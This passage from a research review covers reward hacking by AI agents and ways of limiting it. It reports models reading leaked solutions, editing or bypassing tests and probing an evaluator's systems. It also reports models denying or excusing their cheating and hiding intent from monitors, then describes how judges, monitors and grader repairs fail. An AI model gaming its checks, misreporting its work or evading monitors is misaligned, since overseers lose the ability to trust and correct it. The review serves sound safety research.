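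In separate experiments with five of the models, most used the loopholes more as the games got harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it in every model, but some hacking remained. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under such pressure. When models played ten rounds of Wordle with a memory of earlier rounds, those that opened the solution file once nearly always opened it again.

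Games are a long way from what most agents do at work. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, therefore moved the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They added a folder called "admin" with each task's reference solution and tests, and a program logged every access to those files. Five agents attempted each task once under five versions of the instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files:

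| Model | No warning | "Avoid vulnerabilities" | "There may be a leak" | Solution and test files forbidden | Folder forbidden by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and his co-authors consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew the exact loophole would close it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models but had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the explicit ban left room for interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

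The first column is the hardest to interpret. A note in the folder was supposed to tell agents to keep out, but it only explains what the files are for, so opening them is not clearly a violation. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The log proves that the agent opened the files, but whether this was gaming depends on what the agent had reason to think was allowed. The same doubt applies to the ready-made answers in CheatBench.

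Under the general warning, agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, which is consistent with cheating when stuck. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, when an agent has usually had little time to get stuck, so many agents may just have come across the folder while looking around.

Roth's team call their method "sound but not complete". Every access it records did happen, but it misses agents that exploit other weaknesses, so the rates are a lower bound on all gaming. The rates also depend heavily on the loophole. The four models other than Gemini hacked 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2 per cent in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A low rate in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a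 model will behave well in another.

### Model judges

Evaluators can't plant loopholes in finished runs, so to check those runs for gaming of any kind, they usually ask a language model to read the program or transcript and decide. Some evaluations combine planted loopholes with model judges. *BAITBENCH* (2026), for example, plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two model judges to decide whether an agent's improvement came from one. Its average gaming rates for seven agents range from 20.8 to 76.1 per cent, but the reliability of these figures depends on the judges.

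The judges in EvilGenie, which saw only the problem and the final program, did well. Human reviewers had found 12 cases of gaming among 308 programs, and GPT-5 missed two of them and raised three false alarms. Four of these five errors were on problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, where it was debatable what counted as gaming. With only 12 cases, however, two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from 2 to 48 per cent. The reviewers also read mainly programs that an automatic check had flagged, so gaming that escaped every check would not appear among the misses.

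When gaming is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is low, though misses usually get more attention. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, which found gaming in 2.3 per cent of GPT-5's runs. METR's judge missed 16.7 per cent of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, the judge would catch 19 of the 23 gamed runs in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 45 of the 977 clean ones, so about 70 per cent of its alarms would be false.

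Developers commonly deal with false alarms in two ways. One is to choose the false-alarm rate in advance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has judges score runs from 0 to 10 and sets the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of clean runs exceed it. It sets the threshold separately for each judge and environment because judges use different parts of the scale. The other way is to check twice. *FrogNano* (2026) first flags suspicious runs with rules that take little compute, then has a model judge try to discard the false alarms. It tells the judge to expect mostly false alarms.

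Judges do much worse on longer and more varied material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations, 249 of them clean. A language model wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 per cent when it saw one conversation at a time and 63 per cent when it saw ten.

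This detection rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 for gamed conversations and the F1 for clean ones, not the share of gamed conversations caught. On the whole set, a coin toss would score about 50 per cent. A judge that raised no false alarms and caught one gamed conversation in eight would score about 45, although it would be far more useful than a coin toss. Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly cautious, raising no false alarms but missing most of the gaming. The three best judges all flagged the same clean conversation in only 3.5 per cent of cases, but any one of them alone may have raised more false alarms.

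The judges were best at naming mechanical exploits, such as edited tests, and worst at naming those that depend on context, such as using leaked information. They also tended to excuse gaming if the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did. Giving them several conversations at once helped, especially when most of the conversations contained no gaming. GRPO already produces groups of outputs that could be judged together, although its groups share a prompt, while those in TRACE mixed different tasks.

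In a long research run, the judge also has to find where the gaming occurs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected 169 runs of agents doing machine-learning research, with a median length of over a million characters. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is gaming. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of 64.9 per cent at identifying the gaming commands. Since every run contains some gaming, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a judge would wrongly flag a clean run.

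In 128 of those runs, a language model inserted the exploit into an honest transcript. The other 41 contain real exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the candidates for human review, so any gaming it did not flag is missing from the benchmark. Real gaming could therefore be harder to detect than these scores suggest.

A transcript may lack the evidence needed to detect gaming. It shows the agent's commands, but not always which files the grader later read or where the final score came from. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, gave a judge only the task, the transcript and the result for 40 runs. The judge missed 65 per cent of the gamed runs and flagged 62.5 per cent of the clean ones. Their system, which also records activity in the surrounding infrastructure, was right in 96 per cent of cases.

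The judge did worse than guessing would have, so missing evidence can't fully explain its result. With 40 runs, chance may explain part of it, and the judge's definition of gaming may also have differed from the labellers'. The comparison still supports recording more than the transcript, though it comes from the developers of the better-performing system.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal its gaming.

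### Five models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often five models had cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, within a defined scope and under set rules. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a language model reviewed each run and labelled the whole run and individual actions. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It describes the reported cheating rates as lower bounds.

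All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, each out of 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably isn't, provided the monitor missed a similar share of cheating in both. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than raw ability.

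These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. In one test that was unsolvable because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but called it permitted. AISI notes that some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, but self-reports are a poor detector either way. The models in METR's tests disavowed cheating, so a model may condemn cheating in general and still not recognise, or not admit, that it has cheated.

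The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. Many cheating actions came with no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch those cases, but where the reasoning didn't mention the cheating, it would have to judge from the actions alone.

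## How over-optimisation is limited

A developer who finds a model gaming its grader can limit how strongly training optimises the metric, improve the metric itself, or change what the model learns when it finds an exploit. Few methods do more than one of these, and most somewhat reduce ordinary performance.

### Limiting the optimiser

In theory, it's doubtful that a KL penalty does more than stop training sooner. Suppose training runs in rounds, and each round finds the policy with the best average reward after a charge of $1/\eta$ per unit of divergence from the previous round's policy. By the exact solution given earlier, each round multiplies every output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. After $T$ rounds, with no penalty for leaving the reference model, the policy is

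$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta T\, r(x,y)}.$$

This is also the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, stopping after ten rounds gives the same policy as $\beta = 0.2$. In the three-output example, that policy produced correct programs 97.6 per cent of the time. Stopping after eighty rounds gives the same policy as $\beta = 0.025$, which nearly always produced the exploit.

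A real network only approximates these updates, so a penalty might still help in practice. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty while they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. The penalty acted like stopping training sooner. At a given distance from the starting point, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They switched it off for all their other experiments, but warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on how far the policy moves between rounds seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why. The experiment dates from 2022 and used a learned reward, so it is weak evidence about today's training on tests.

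The one practical advantage of a penalty is that an unattended run settles near the optimum for its $\beta$ instead of continuing to drift. But someone has to choose $\beta$. In the three-output example, the goal peaks at a $\beta$ of about 0.15, which only a held-out score would show.

The penalty also makes random grading errors more harmful. Without it, a grader that reverses one verdict in five mostly slows learning. These errors reduce the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.6, so with the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the initial odds of a correct answer by $e^{0.6/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. If the model starts with a pass rate of 25 per cent and $\beta = 0.5$, it then reaches 53 per cent instead of 71, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi use the same point to explain why some studies found lasting damage from random noise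 and others only a delay.

In early stopping, the developer scores saved versions of the model on a held-out measure at regular intervals from the start of training and keeps the one that scores highest. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak grader, stopping at step 200 would have kept the quarter of the HealthBench gain that later training lost. The method fails if the held-out score shares the grader's flaw. In their run with a strong grader, the HealthBench score rose until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. Stopping also ends any real progress the model was still making on other problems.

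Bounded selection leaves the weights alone and caps the number of samples in best-of-n. In the three-output example, the chance of returning a correct program is

$$0.999^n - 0.699^n,$$

because the batch must contain no exploit and at least one correct program. The chance is 94 per cent with 8 samples, peaks at 98 per cent with 16, and falls to 37 per cent with 1,000. A small cap therefore protects against rare exploits but not against common ones. Wahi notes that selection can exploit a scorer without any learning. Since the weights don't change, though, an exploit on one question doesn't make an exploit on the next more likely. The user pays for the extra samples on every question, and in Gao's experiments the gold score peaked lower with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

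### More tests and better graders

Limits of this kind apply equally to good and bad uses of the score. Better tests remove the reward for particular wrong outputs, but the benefit depends on whether the model was exploiting gaps in the original tests. In Zhang's experiment, the much larger MBPP+ test suite stopped many false rewards but hardly changed the held-out score.

Good tests are hard to write. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's finding that 61.9 per cent of repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. Such a repair replaces false positives with false negatives. Rajan also built a loop that ran each repair in an isolated environment before accepting it. The loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

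Hidden tests stop a model from storing the expected answers if it can't access the test files. Agents often can, so developers also have to restrict file access and protect the scoring code. According to Gupta and Joshi, a set of such measures by Thaman cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and left task success unchanged. That result comes from evaluating finished models, though, and a model in training has far more attempts to find another exploit.

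Replacing a grader with a more accurate one brings smaller gains than one might expect. In mathematics, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, using a small model to recheck rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 per cent longer. In another, a checker that was much more accurate on fixed examples added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

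An exact grader may be too slow or expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried using one occasionally in their arithmetic experiments. When a faulty grader had caused a plateau, using the exact grader every tenth step was enough to ensure that progress was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they needed the exact grader every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

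### Several graders at once

A developer can also score each output with several graders and use the lowest score as the reward. As with the combined translation metrics, an exploit can raise the average of two scores by raising one more than it lowers the other. If the two scores started out equal, the same exploit would lower the minimum. However, a correct output gets a low reward if any one grader wrongly rejects it. If two pass-or-fail graders each reject a tenth of correct outputs and their errors are independent, together they will reject 19 per cent of them.

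Adding a second grader doesn't correct a flaw that both graders share. Suppose each of two graders accepts one wrong output in ten. If their errors are independent, only one wrong output in a hundred gets past both, but if they accept the same wrong outputs, the second grader makes no difference. During training, wrong outputs that only one grader accepts earn nothing and become rarer, while those that both accept keep earning the full reward, so a small shared flaw can end up accounting for every wrong output that remains.

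More graders of the same kind help little. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $k$ of them reduces noise only as much as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders would. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, carried about two effective votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting. Another study reported larger gains from a method that estimates what the judges have in common, but neither study used the combined judges as a reward in training.

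Combining graders that work differently is more promising, as the pairing of BLEURT with BERTScore showed. A hybrid of a program and a language model does this too, but its effect depends on how the two are combined. Requiring both to accept an answer reduces false positives. Many hybrids instead use the language model only to recheck answers that the program has rejected, which recovers correct answers but also accepts any wrong answer that can fool the language model.

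### Mixing in demonstrations or a reward model

An imitation term in the objective kept summaries readable under ROUGE and helped prevent the BLEURT collapse. Unlike a KL penalty, it measures the probability the model assigns to human-written examples. If a policy produces an exploit 1 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps its probabilities in proportion, the imitation loss rises by only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 per example. At 50 per cent it rises by 0.69, and it grows without limit as the exploit's share approaches 100 per cent. The term is therefore much better at preventing complete collapse than occasional gaming. It also needs good examples, and weighting it heavily makes it harder for the model to surpass them.

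Combining a program's check of the answer with a learned reward can give the model something to learn from when every attempt fails, but the model may learn to exploit the learned reward. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. When such a model supplied the whole reward, a policy of 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit it, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71 to 31 per cent. A 2026 method called VeriGate avoided this failure. It uses the step scores only when the program has rejected every answer in a group, so they can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. VeriGate doesn't address errors in the program itself.

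### Repairing graders through attack

Developers usually repair a grader after somebody finds an exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search for exploits and the repair. One language model, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model changes the grader to block that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. The hacker then attacks the repaired grader, and the loop repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

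The hacker can read the grader's code, which is meant to make up for using a weak model. On KernelBench, where a program for a graphics chip must be correct and fast, the reported speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. A hacker that had read the code slowed the reference program down and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers without the code did not find this trick in 49 attempts.

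After Gemini 3 Flash made repairs, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate in attacking KernelBench fell from 76 per cent to zero, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61 per cent to zero. These results are less impressive because all the KernelBench tasks used share one grader. On 77 varied tasks from Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 39 to 17 per cent. When it had instructions for known exploits, its rate fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

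Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method in October. They run the grader in a separate environment and copy over only the files that it needs, so an agent can't edit the tests or replace the software they depend on. They also replay known honest solutions against each repair, and another model reviews it for changes to the task. GPT-5.6 Luna did the repairs for 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5 then attacked the results. The figures are percentages of attempts:

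| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate environment only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| One repair after up to 15 attacks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Full loop, up to 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Full loop without checks on repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

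Separation alone blocked most of the known exploits. The repeated repairs helped most against an attacker that could read the code, but that attacker still succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts.

The last row shows the typical failure, a grader so strict that it rejects honest work. In the June study, the only check on KernelBench repairs was a single reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate compilation method that the reference didn't use. Graders can reject more honest work even with all the checks. On SETA, a set of automatically generated computing tasks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent.

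One Terminal Bench task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single repair may not be enough. The hacker replaced the function that compares results with one that does nothing. After the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote that too, then later skipped tests and exited early. Attacks with the code succeeded in all three attempts against the version with a single repair and in none against the final version.

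These results bear on the co-adaptation part of the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which predicts that new exploits replace old ones. New exploits kept appearing, but successive repairs still lowered the success rate of attackers with access to the code, with diminishing returns. Across the 102 tasks, the rate fell from 96 per cent before the first repair to 77 after two rounds, 67 after ten and 63 after fifteen. Unlike a policy in training, however, the attacker in these experiments did not learn from one round of repairs to the next.

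Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work. Their attackers were told to cheat and had three attempts per task, so the rates show which exploits exist, not how often a model in training would use them. A remaining rate of 12 per cent could still matter, because one success in a group of eight samples is enough for GRPO to reinforce an exploit.

### Filtering and penalties

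Developers who can't close every loophole can try to keep the model from learning to use them. Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from about 200 cheating examples to rewrite the test in the number puzzle.

| Change | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | Levels off near 40% |
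| Strict prohibition | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Lower reward for detected cheating | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Prompt that reveals the loophole during training | Almost none once the prompt is removed | Drops early, then partly recovers |
| No cheating examples in fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

Filtering the examples worked best. It needs an exact check of each solution, but only once, before reinforcement learning starts. It can't help with a model that finds the exploit without seeing any examples, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did.

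The penalty reduced a cheating output's reward from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Under GRPO, a partial penalty like this should discourage cheating on problems the model can sometimes solve, but not on those it can't. In a group of eight with two honest passes, one exploit and five failures, the exploit's advantage is +1.29 without a penalty and −0.07 with $p = 0.75$. If the other seven samples all fail, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 with or without the penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Giving detected cheating the same reward as failure would remove that incentive.

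As the penalty increased, the cheating rate also fell on other programming tasks, from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCode problems.

Cheating is unusually easy to detect in the puzzle, because the only way to cheat is to edit a file, and comparing the files reveals the edit. Most tasks need a less reliable monitor, which will penalise some honest work and miss some cheating. The policy can then learn to avoid detection instead of cheating less. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a reasoning model under pressure from a monitor hid its intentions in its written reasoning and kept cheating at a high rate.

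Signals inside the network may be harder to disguise. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Wu and Tang in which training lowered a sample's advantage if the model's internal activity resembled shortcut-taking. In Phi-4-mini, a small model, the cheating rate fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent, and the success rate on LeetCode problems rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the evidence covers only one exploit.

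Forbidding exploits in the prompt requires no monitor, but it is unreliable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with prompts that described three exploits and requested, tolerated or forbade them. Forbidding them delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. One model could still identify the exploits as cheating, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

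### Inoculation prompting

The prompt that revealed the loophole in Khalifa's comparison is an example of inoculation prompting. In this method, the training prompt requests or permits the exploit, and the developer removes that instruction before using the model. The idea is that a model told to exploit a test learns to follow an unusual instruction rather than to exploit tests by default.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique for imitation training. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and added an instruction to every training prompt to write code that works only on that test. When later given an ordinary prompt, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also outperformed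 the original model, even though every training example hard-coded the answer, presumably because it still learned Python and the expected format from the examples.

This fits how imitation training works. If the instruction already makes the cheating program probable, the loss is small and the weights don't need to change much. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But in an experiment on flattery, just changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective.

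In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so an instruction that permits cheating also produces more of it. Khalifa's models cheated on nearly every puzzle with the instruction in place. Almost none cheated after it was removed, but honest performance recovered only partly. This is probably because when every sample in a group cheats successfully, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about the puzzle.

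Other researchers have had less success at removing the cheating itself. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks with an exploitable grader and tested it with four different system prompts. With inoculation, the model still cheated in 23 to 45 per cent of cases. The model trained without any countermeasure cheated in 49.8 per cent of cases under the prompt used in training. PPR, a regularisation method the paper introduces, reduced cheating more consistently and kept the gain in accuracy.

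Anthropic's 2025 study used inoculation for a different purpose, to stop cheating on tests from spreading to other misconduct. Its inoculation prompt explicitly permitted the models to cheat, which reduced other misconduct, though the models still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe inoculation as the most reliable of the countermeasures the study tested.

They also reproduced the effect in a small open experiment, training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They ran each condition five times. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct, which included whether they would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The inoculated models also cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models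 that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to provide the same protection in advance, without changing the training prompt. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as useful to developers. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's stated approval of cheating therefore does not show that inoculation has worked.

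The evidence on prompting is also mixed. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation, and Jose and Stastny do not identify any single difference that would explain the disagreement.

Even when inoculation appears to work, the bad behaviour may return under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious assistant, and found that it misbehaved again under various system prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue during training. Prompts containing the word brought back misconduct, and prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym often did too. This is especially worrying for coding agents, since an ordinary request to make the tests pass is similar to some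 inoculation prompts. A developer would have to test the model under many such prompts to know whether inoculation has worked.

### Which method fits which failure

The methods address different failures, so the table does not rank them. Unless noted otherwise, the last column describes evidence that a method limits gaming or over-optimisation during training.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Access it needs | Strength of evidence |
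|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Drift towards rare exploits in a long run | Reference model, and a held-out score to set $\beta$ | Weak for any benefit beyond stopping sooner; the direct test is from 2022 |
| Early stopping | Quality that rises and then falls | Held-out score with different flaws from the grader's | Moderate; measured curves show the peak, but finding it in practice depends on the held-out score |
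| Bounded selection | Rare exploits | Grader available for every question | Moderate for selection; it involves no training |
| More and hidden tests | Wrong outputs that the grader always accepts | Correct tests that the model can't read or edit | Moderate; the benefit is small if the model wasn't exploiting the gaps |
| Lowest score of several graders | Exploits that fool only one grader | Graders with different flaws | Weak; mostly theory and tests outside training |
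| Imitation term | Collapse into fragments or a single output | Good human examples | Moderate; clear results, but on small translation and summarisation models |
| Attack and repair | Exploitable grading code | Grader's code, isolated environment and honest solutions | Strong for blocking attacks; untested in training |
| Filtering examples | Cheating copied from another model | One exact check of the training data | Moderate; a clean comparison on one model and one puzzle |
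| Penalty for detected gaming | Exploits that a monitor can recognise | Reliable detector throughout training | Moderate where detection is exact, weak elsewhere |
| Inoculation prompting | Spread from cheating to other misconduct | Control of the training prompt and knowledge of the exploit | Moderate; one replication succeeded and one did not, and some prompts undo the effect |
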